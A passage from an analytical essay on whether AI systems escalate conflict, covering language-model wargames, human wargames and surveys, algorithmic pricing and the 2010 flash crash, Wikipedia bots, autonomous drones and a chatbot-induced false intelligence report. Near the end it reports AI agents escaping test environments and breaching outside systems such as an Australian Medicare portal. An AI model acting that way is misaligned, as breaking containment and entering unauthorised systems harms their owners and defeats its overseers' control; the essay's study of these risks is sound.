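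The referee, which decides what each move leads to, can also affect the result. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in open-ended wargames, a language model's words may determine both what a player tries to do and what then happens in the simulated world, and he lists escalation through adjudication among the dangers. The experiment by Rivera and colleagues is open to this problem because GPT-3.5, which had the highest escalation score as a player, described the consequences in every simulation. Rivera and colleagues did not expect this choice to affect the results much, but a run with a different model as referee would be a simple check.

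Matlin argues that nobody should use such games to inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that outsiders can audit, but he thinks they are useful for finding faults in language models that might influence decisions. This seems the better use, because a game can show that a model is capable of a dangerous choice even if it can't show how often the model would make that choice in a real crisis.

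### What a few words can change

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the eight-nation wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tested some simple ways to reduce escalation. In one, they added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words, asking each nation to think privately about de-escalation before it acted. In another, they lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They ran ten simulations with each change.

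| Change | Average score | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | 11.1 |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | – |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 6.7 |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 6.5 |

The de-escalation prompt, which asked the model to plan for restraint, reduced the average score by 57 per cent, while using the lowest temperature reduced it by 48 per cent. Each reduced violent actions by more than 80 per cent, and the prompt eliminated nuclear actions. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

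Low temperature may help because it makes rare, extreme actions less likely. Other nations may retaliate against an unprovoked attack, so preventing a few such attacks could also prevent the retaliation. Elbaum and Panter did not test this explanation, but they could by running only one nation's model at low temperature and observing how the other seven nations act.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that earlier scores were not fixed properties of the models, but it covers only one small model and the neutral start, which is too narrow to show that the danger is under control. Scores also rose over the 14 days with every change they tried. In Richardson's equations, a race that will level off and one that will run away can look almost the same early on, so a slower rise does not prove that the conflict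 would settle.

They also gave the prompt to all eight nations and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. In a real rivalry, one side might adopt such a prompt without the other. GPT-5.2's defeats in open-ended scenarios suggest that restraint could then put that side at a disadvantage, at least under rules that reward force.

Wording can also increase escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a simulated dispute over Greenland, reports that all eight models it tested became more escalatory when the scenario was framed around coercion. In one game, Mistral Large 3 reached the highest escalation score while telling few detectable lies, so a monitor that looked only for deception would have missed the escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English and asks whether another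 language might make models more restrained.

Two states that use the same model could behave quite differently because of their names alone. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) informally tested whether newer models would destroy a missile battery to save 1,000 of their own side's civilians, at the cost of 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 cases when the enemy civilians were Iranian, but in none of 32 when they were American. It struck China in 10 of 12 cases when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China.

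Tests made up of separate questions show this kind of variation most clearly, because no rival reacts to the answers. Elbaum and Panter describe a benchmark by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) that compared seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios and 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. Llama 3.1 8B chose escalation far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. The temperature was zero throughout, so randomness can't explain the differences.

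### Newer models and learning between games

The models' aggressiveness did not carry over well from one experiment to another. Claude Sonnet was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's baseline games, but Claude Sonnet 4 escalated consistently in Payne's tournament. GPT-5 attacked almost every time in the simple game, while GPT-5.2 held back in the nuclear crisis until it faced a deadline. Both the model versions and the rules differed, so these results can't show which caused the reversal.

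Newer versions have since replaced all the models in Payne's tournament, as he expected. *Trigger-Happy AI?* adds that Claude Sonnet 4 was already out of date at the time, because Sonnet 4.5 had come out before GPT-5.2. A change of version can matter a great deal. Fitoussi found large differences between nationalities in Sonnet 5.5's answers, but in two other models of the same generation, these differences were weaker (Haiku 5.5) or did not appear (Opus 5.5).

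More systematic work on recent models includes a nuclear-policy benchmark from Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *Introducing NDM Bench* (Scale AI, 3 December 2026) presents it as an extension of their earlier work on foreign-policy decisions. The benchmark examines how models answer nuclear-policy questions, but it doesn't test how two models behave after twenty turns against each other. Payne has published his code, so researchers could rerun his tournament on current models to find out whether deadlines still have such a strong effect.

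The largest gap in these experiments is learning between encounters, which newer models alone would not fill. The models could adapt within a game, as Gemini did when it learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats. But Payne found that Claude's opponents failed to adjust to its habit of exceeding its nuclear signals, even though the pattern was visible in their records. In a real rivalry, engineers could study that pattern after the first crisis and train the next version of their model to expect it, while Claude's developers changed Claude too. An experiment on this slower kind of learning would need a long series of crises, with both sides retraining their models after each one.

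## Wargames and surveys with human players

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that when language models play both sides of a crisis, the results are evidence about language models. For now, people decide whether to field autonomous systems, how much freedom to give them and how to respond to a rival's. Researchers have studied these decisions with survey experiments and wargames, in which people act out an imagined conflict. Some results suggest that autonomy makes escalation more likely and others suggest it makes escalation less likely, partly because the studies varied different things.

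### A blockade by one destroyer

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND staged a future conflict in East Asia. China was the strongest power in the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used these settings to signal resolve. An account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan gives the main moves:

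1. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that supported its decisions. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences on full autonomy. China only watched.
3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
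4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard. These were the first deaths.
7. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

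The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The moves above are clearer evidence of two other causes. The American players could not tell what the AI's blockade meant, and China may have thought it could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft at little risk. China's opponents eventually found these attacks unacceptable and chose to sink a crewed submarine.

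RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that humans send in a crisis, especially signals of de-escalation, though this is a judgement that the game did not measure. According to the Sasakawa account, such signals are usually subtle and depend on context, so even people need long experience of a rival to read them. This seems plausible, because restraint is often ambiguous. A warship that turns away may be backing down, moving to a better firing position or going to refuel, whereas a missile launch is much harder to misread.

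According to RAND, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces at risk are machines, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are at risk. In the wargame, the United States and Japan were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. However, their arrangement left them reacting to China, which largely decided when to escalate.

Wong values wargames because a single game can reveal a danger that its designers had not thought of. But one game can't show how likely that danger is, because other players might have ignored the blockade or negotiated after the cargo ship sank. RAND's players also didn't repeat the crisis with conventional forces, so the game can't establish that autonomy caused the escalation. League and Dawson add that wargames, unlike real crises, strongly bias players towards action.

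### What players know about a rival's AI

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a more controlled test. In early 2023, CSIS ran two exercises with a total of 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that Purple had AI systems. Everything else was the same, and Purple followed a script in which it escalated every round.

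In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, which CSIS had graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. The average level did not differ significantly between the players who knew Purple's capabilities and those who didn't. Those who knew chose more of the mildest responses, ten against four. Those who didn't know chose more at level 3, which made up 60 per cent of their responses, against 36 per cent for the other group. Both groups gave similar ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation in the later rounds.

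The players' responses differed significantly in the third round, after Purple had launched conventional strikes across the region. Players who knew about Purple's AI capabilities favoured limited strikes that left a way out of the crisis. The others responded more forcefully, though still without nuclear weapons, arguing that they needed to "escalate to de-escalate". If this result holds, a state that hides its algorithms may provoke a stronger attack. Scharre had warned that secrecy would make the interaction between algorithms unpredictable, and in this game it also affected how people responded to them.

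The difference could be due to chance. CSIS reported about six comparisons. If there were no real differences, six independent tests at the 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one significant result about 26 per cent of the time. The findings of no difference are also weak evidence. With 14 or 15 players in a group, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large.

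The game did not test whether AI is inherently escalatory, although CSIS said the first-round result contradicted that view. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so there was no comparison group facing a rival without it. CSIS recommends adding one. Because Purple followed a script, the players could not calm it down or provoke it further, so the game measured only Green's response to an escalating rival and not how that rival would respond to Green.

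### When nobody dies

In RAND's game, attacks on machines eventually led to human deaths, but other research suggests that the loss of a machine can limit escalation. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team planned the American response after hostile forces shot down a reconnaissance aircraft in friendly airspace. For four teams, the aircraft was an uncrewed Predator. For the other three, it was a similar plane whose four crew members died.

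All three teams that lost a crew planned airstrikes, and most also wanted to send troops across the border to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone planned an attack, and one player joked about the loss. These teams preferred diplomatic protests and armed escorts for later flights.

The result is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only seven teams. If three of the seven would have planned airstrikes regardless of what they had lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only 1 time in 35.

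*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) supports the finding with a survey experiment on military officers and proposes two reasons for it. Leaders who lose a drone feel less need to weaken the rival or protect their reputation, and are less angry. Lin-Greenberg cites two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

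Drones may make losses more common, so overall escalation may not fall even if each loss provokes a weaker reaction. CNAS examined both effects in a 2016 survey experiment that varied the type of aircraft between respondents (CNAS 2017). The table gives the share who supported each action. The first row comes from AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* and covers the whole survey. The other two come from CNAS and cover the American public.

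| Action | Uncrewed | Crewed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the aircraft into disputed territory | almost 70% | 38% |
| Shoot down a rival's aircraft there | 72% | 45% |
| Shoot down a rival's aircraft after losing one's own | 23% | 64% |

Treating these shares as the probabilities of three successive steps gives a rough idea of their combined effect. A drone would be sent and shot down about 50 per cent of the time, and a crewed aircraft about 17 per cent. But the whole sequence, including retaliation, would occur about 12 per cent of the time with a drone and 11 per cent with a crewed aircraft. Greater risk-taking before a loss could therefore cancel out the restraint after it. These figures are only illustrative, because the share of people who support an action is not the probability that a government takes it.

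Players in another RAND game took this kind of risk when they used robotic combat vehicles as armed scouts and often as bait (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*).

The Forge contrasts Lin-Greenberg's findings with a report from CNA, an American research organisation, which argued that automated systems are likely to cause escalation. CNA's argument was largely conceptual and lacked real cases. Lin-Greenberg's evidence is stronger, but his games show the effect of having nobody aboard, not of letting software decide, because a person flies a Predator by remote control. The games also end after one response, whereas in RAND's game the side that lost machines killed people only after several incidents.

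### Experts and language models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts for a wargame. The experts formed 48 teams, each advising an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, each team recommended a response and set rules for using an AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the advice, and it misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. In the second move, each team planned what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of experts.

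The experts' choices depended on whether China was trying to escalate or preserve the status quo. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training, which varied at random, had no detectable effect on their choices. Forty-eight teams may be too few to reveal a modest effect, but it would be worrying if commanders gave an unreliable weapon as much freedom as a reliable one.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. Strangely, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the president's instructions gave priority to protecting American lives, limiting damage to the fleet and avoiding escalation, in that order.

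The next table gives the probability of aggressive action in the second move, depending on how a team had acted in the first.

| Players | After aggressive action | After de-escalatory action |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Early restraint was a better sign of later restraint among the experts than among GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The difference between the experts and GPT-4 was well within the margin of error.

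The final results are more mixed than Payne's summary of this research, which says the models were significantly more aggressive than people. When the models wrote out a discussion between team members before choosing, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about as aggressive as the experts, and GPT-4o was more aggressive. The discussions were unrealistic because the imaginary players rarely disagreed. Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

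*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, reports a very different result when people faced an AI team directly. A team playing China faced human American leaders in one game and an AI version of them in another. The China team backed down against the humans, who showed more willingness to fight. When the AI tried to limit the confrontation, the China team attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion. NSI suggests that the AI's caution encouraged the attack. Restraint by only one side may therefore encourage aggression, although this was a single comparison and Americans played China. In a different tabletop game, described by Breaking Defense, experts still favoured safety rules for uncrewed craft even if only one side followed them.

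Both studies are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about models. Lamparth and colleagues appear to have used the game archived as *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas). Its last recorded session was in November 2024, several generations of models ago. In September 2026, League and Dawson still listed comparisons between AI and human play as work to be done. They warn that running one model a thousand times measures its behaviour precisely but can't reveal its bias.

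### Threats that nobody can call off

The players in RAND's game used autonomy settings to show resolve. The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Thomas Schelling applied similar reasoning to nuclear threats. A leader might not dare to carry out a threat that would ruin both sides, but a machine set to launch automatically would carry it out anyway.

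Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian warning to NATO countries not to intervene. The warning was either a vague statement, an explicit nuclear threat with the weapons under human control, or an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system.

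Respondents found explicit threats more credible than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples gave some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental nuclear launch, while members of parliament did not. Compared with a vague threat, the automated threat also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending.

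This suggests a reason why a government might knowingly remove a safeguard. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that nuclear powers may have an incentive to automate parts of their command systems so that rivals believe their threats, though if both sides did this, neither could back down. The incentive is probably weaker than the survey implies, because respondents could take the automated system's existence for granted. A real government would have to convince its rival that the system was switched on and that nobody could stop it. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, which Schwartz and Horowitz describe, would not have met that standard, because it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

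### Separating the two effects

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from confusing who chooses the response with whether anybody dies when a vehicle is lost. The next table shows where there is controlled evidence.

| | Crew lost | No crew aboard |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the response | Airstrikes by all 3 of Lin-Greenberg's teams | Airstrikes by none of his 4 teams |
| Software chooses the response | No controlled test in these studies | No controlled test in these studies |

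A better experiment would test all four combinations of people or software choosing the immediate responses and vehicles with or without crews. Two teams would play against each other, and the organisers would assign the combination at random. If human deaths drive escalation, conflicts would grow mainly when crews were at risk, whereas if the main problem is delegation to software, they would grow even when every vehicle was empty.

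Further versions of the wargame could show why delegating decisions to software was dangerous. In one, the software would wait as long as a human team normally takes before it acted. If this reduced escalation, speed was part of the cause. In another, each team would receive an accurate description of the rival's response rules, which should reduce escalation if the cause was teams misreading their rivals. To test whether software recognises restraint, the organisers could make one side withdraw its ships halfway through and compare how human and automated opponents responded.

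An experiment of this size is feasible. The 48 teams that Lamparth and colleagues assembled could play 24 two-sided games, or six for each cell of the table. That would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one Lin-Greenberg found, but not a small one. The games would have to continue well beyond the first loss, because a side that barely reacts to losing one drone may react differently to losing its tenth.

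## Automated systems that have met in markets, online and in war

The wargames do not show what happens when software chooses the responses on both sides. Automated systems have been meeting outside the laboratory for years, and they have escalated most clearly in markets, where owners let software act alone because a single price or trade rarely costs much. In the best-known recent incidents from war and cyber conflict, only one side's software was acting, and it faced people or equipment that could not respond.

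### A biology book for $23 million

The two Amazon booksellers of 2011 are still the simplest real example of runaway escalation. Michael Eisen recounted in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that a member of his biology laboratory went online to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

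Eisen kept reloading the page until he had worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath slightly undercut its rival, bordeebook, and some hours later bordeebook raised its price to about 1.27 times profnath's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.2684, so they doubled about every three days. By the end of Eisen's second day of watching, the more expensive copy cost $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds of the same two rules give a price of about $23,698,700, within $50 of its actual peak on 18 April.

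Each rule made some sense alone. Profnath presumably owned the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have a copy. It had a better reputation with buyers, so it could advertise the book at a higher price and, if somebody ordered it, buy profnath's copy and keep the difference. But neither rule had an upper limit, and neither seems to have depended on whether the book was selling.

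*Algorithmic pricing on Amazon* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) reports that the climb ended when profnath noticed it. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again about 1.27 times as high, so bordeebook was still using its old rule. If profnath had also gone back to its old rule, the climb would have started again. Resetting the price did not change the loop gain, and only a change to one of the rules could make the pair safe.

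Here two automated systems were reacting only to each other, and neither was learning. They did almost no harm, because buyers could ignore both listings. Eisen and his friends did start to think about how to exploit sellers whose prices they could predict to five digits. In the more serious military equivalent, a third country that knew two rivals' response rules could set them against each other with one small provocation.

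### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash involved far more money and many more programs. It began in the market for E-mini contracts, which let traders bet on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The table is based on the joint report of the two American market regulators, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) and in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Times are New York time.

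| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance against a fall in its shares |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, which fast trading firms and other buyers at first absorb |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price of the contracts falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast firms trade over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but end up with only about 200 more than before |
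| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the exchange's software stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to recover |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. When trading rose, it sold faster, as CNNMoney explained in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). On most days this is a sensible way to avoid swamping a market, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

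Much of the trading that afternoon came from fast firms passing the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In fifteen seconds these firms traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Those trades would have raised the program's target for the next minute by 2,430 contracts (9 per cent of 27,000). The program's measure of demand was therefore about twelve times too high, at least for this part of the trading.

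Suppose each contract the program sells leads to V contracts of trading in the next minute. The program then sells 0.09V more contracts in response. This number is the loop gain, and the rule becomes dangerous when it exceeds one, which happens when V is above about 11. V is hard to measure because a lot of the trading would have happened anyway. But the rule was safe only while each contract changed hands a limited number of times, and the program did not check this.

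Not everyone accepted the regulators' explanation, as Euromoney reported in *Hot potato may be a red herring*. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, defended the fund in a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). The exchange pointed out that the order was only 1.3 per cent of the day's trading and that market sentiment had worsened before it began. The percentage is correct but rather misleading, because the day's total counts a contract again each time it changes hands. A better comparison is with what the fast firms and smaller market makers were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of the order.

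Other disputes concern how the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by posting large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing.

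Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the fast firms had behaved differently on 6 May. They had records of every trade by more than 15,000 accounts, and classed the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders. They estimated how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second over the three days before the crash, then checked whether this relationship changed on the day. It changed for the smaller market makers when prices fell, but not for the high-frequency traders.

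The fast firms could have contributed to the crash without changing their trading rules, because an unchanged rule can feed a crash under unusual conditions. The Amazon booksellers hadn't changed their rules either. Shortly before the pause, the fast firms sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, while the price dropped steeply. Kirilenko and colleagues avoid saying whether the sales caused the drop or the drop caused the sales, because holdings and prices affect each other. Their result implies that an alarm set to detect departures from the fast firms' normal behaviour would not have gone off during the crash.

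The exchange's software imposed the five-second pause because a chain of automatic orders was about to move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new opening price. The fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and the price recovered while it sold them. This suggests that the steepest part of the fall came more from the programs' reactions to each other than from the size of the order.

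This evidence comes from a single afternoon, and buyers might have returned at those prices even without the pause. The pause also did little for other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels, and some of these shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover.

Automated systems reacted to each other in the flash crash. But there were many of them, people were trading too, and the programs were competing for profit, not aiming to bring the market down.

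### Bots that undo each other's work

Wikipedia offers a slower and much longer record. Volunteers run bots, programs that make routine edits such as fixing spelling or adding links. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) collected every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts. A revert undoes another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the article.

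On the English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, while each person reverted other people 3 times. Bots averaged 24 such reverts on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. Bots were also more likely than people to revert each other back and forth, sometimes for years. Most of these reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, which have slightly different naming rules.

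The comparison with people exaggerates the conflict, because bots make far more edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. They also believe the conflict has since ended. In 2013 many editions began taking their language links from a shared database, Wikidata, so the bots no longer had to maintain them separately.

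Geiger and Halfaker (2018), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the study and rejected its main conclusion. They examined the purpose of the edits as well as counting them, and found that the overwhelming majority of supposed fights were routine work, some of it collaborative. For example, one bot might update a link to an article after the article is renamed, and a second bot might restore the old link a year later when the article gets its old title back. The count would include the second edit as a revert, although both edits were correct.

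The rebuttal is convincing on the main point, and it also applies to other attempts to measure escalation from records of behaviour, because a count of hostile-looking acts doesn't show that one act caused another. The studies of language models had a similar difficulty, since a high escalation score could come from two separate tendencies.

Even the real conflicts among Wikipedia's bots did not escalate. Two bots that kept reversing each other's edits were reacting to each other, but their reverts did not get bigger. The reverts usually came about a month apart, partly because bots work through articles in turn. This pattern is closer to a wasteful limit cycle than to runaway escalation.

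### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones have killed people without a human operator choosing the individual target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two cases. In 2024, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that his side knew everything in the chosen area would be dead. In July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator targeted propane tanks at a petrol station in the Zaporizhzhia region. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering, killing three civilians.

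Neither case was an encounter between automated systems. The first was an attack on soldiers in a field, and the second was an attack on fuel tanks and civilians. The attacks are evidence that the two armies will let software choose a target during a war, within an area or category that a person has set.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that weapons of this kind may find opportunities their designers did not foresee, and he cites the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues as support. The agents in that experiment needed hundreds of millions of games to discover their tricks, and his account of the two attacks does not suggest that a drone was learning as it flew. The experiment is better evidence of what training could produce than of how a finished weapon behaves on one mission.

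The two sides adapt to each other, but people do most of the adapting. A jammer drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Drone makers have responded by changing frequencies, trailing a fibre-optic cable from the drone, and adding software that can steer the last part of the flight without the pilot. Engineers on the other side examine captured drones and adjust their jammers or build new defences, and the drone makers must respond again. Each round may take weeks or months.

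This is the slow kind of learning loop, in which systems change between missions. So far it looks like a race in skill, because a new way to get around a jammer makes an attack more likely to succeed without making the next attack larger. The governments decide how many drones to build and what to attack, for many reasons besides the rival's latest jammer.

A drone that loses the link to its operator is usually wasted, so jamming gives the other side a strong reason to let drones finish their missions on their own. Better jamming makes it worthwhile to automate more of the flight. After enough rounds of this, both armies could have weapons that are far more autonomous than either wanted at the start, even though engineers approved each step.

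The two sides' software would meet directly if a self-steering interceptor chased an attack drone that could dodge by itself. This would be a nearly zero-sum contest over one aircraft. It would escalate only if the software could also order a larger attack in response to a loss.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

The incident that came closest to a clash between great powers involved a chatbot rather than an autonomous weapon. Lillis and Cohen (2026) of CNN broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

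According to Schuler's summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the error went through these steps:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other.
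4. The military began to prepare an interception. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". American commands did not respond to requests for comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The basic sequence is detailed enough to take seriously, but the remark about war is one person's judgement. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. A war would have required China to respond with force and the United States to respond in turn.

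The episode resembles the gust of wind in the story of the two drones, a false start that could have set off a chain of reactions if both sides had been ready to react. People would have made each of the decisions that followed, but based on a false belief. The episode can't be an example of two systems escalating in response to each other, because no automated system on the Chinese side was involved and China had not reacted to anything.

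In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) sees the incident as a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output and overlook problems it hasn't flagged. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told him there were bad intelligence officers before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the information came from.

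The check worked partly because boarding a ship is slow. Crews had to prepare and aircraft had to fly out, which left time for somebody to read the evidence again. If a system that could fire within seconds had made the same error, there would have been no time for this. CNN's sources described earlier comparable mistakes and said that the American armed forces have no joint standard for catching them.

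### AI agents that broke into outside systems

AI agents have also broken into systems that their developers never meant them to enter. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). Reuters reported in December that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

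These intrusions match half of the "flash war" that Velez-Green imagined, because they are hostile-looking acts that no person ordered. The missing half is a defence that automatically traces the intruder and strikes back. A firewall or login page can block an agent, which may then try another way in, but it doesn't attack the agent's owner. In the Australian case, the government first learned of the breach about three months after it happened, which is too slow for escalation at machine speed.

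The delay prevented a fast reaction, but relying on such delays would be unwise. If a government had spotted the breach at once and blamed a rival state, it might have retaliated against the wrong party. Better detection removes the delay, which makes it more important to find out who or what is behind an intrusion before responding.

States and groups hostile to each other already use AI in this field. Schuler notes that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had disrupted an actor linked to Iran that was using its Claude models to track American naval forces. The actor also used Claude to look for weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and control systems. A person was directing the software, and the target was equipment. As with the ship and the drones, there was no automated opponent.

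### Would states hand over the authority?

Sceptics attribute the absence of military examples to states' own interests. RAND's 2025 analysis of AI as a cause of war argues that states have reasons to withhold the authority that runaway escalation would require, and Horowitz makes much the same point about nuclear weapons. Few decisions matter more to leaders than whether to go to war. A machine able to make that decision would threaten its owner's survival as well as the rival's and bring little benefit in peacetime, so even a government indifferent to its enemy's safety would have reason to withhold that authority.

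Booksellers and trading firms had little reason to keep the final decision for themselves. A bookseller who gives a program full control over prices risks an unsold book, and a trading firm risks money but can cap its losses. A government has more reason to keep the final decision, because delegating the use of force risks a war.

Governments have also put some of this reluctance in writing. Keating recalls that in 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. This is modest evidence, since neither government seems to have wanted to give AI that authority. The statement also leaves out conventional weapons, where most of the pressure to automate lies.

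The public record is a poor measure of how often near misses happen, because militaries rarely announce them. The ship incident became known only months later, through anonymous sources. Weapons that pick their own human targets are also very new. If two rivals' autonomous forces have hardly ever met, the lack of a runaway between them is little evidence of what would happen if they met every day.

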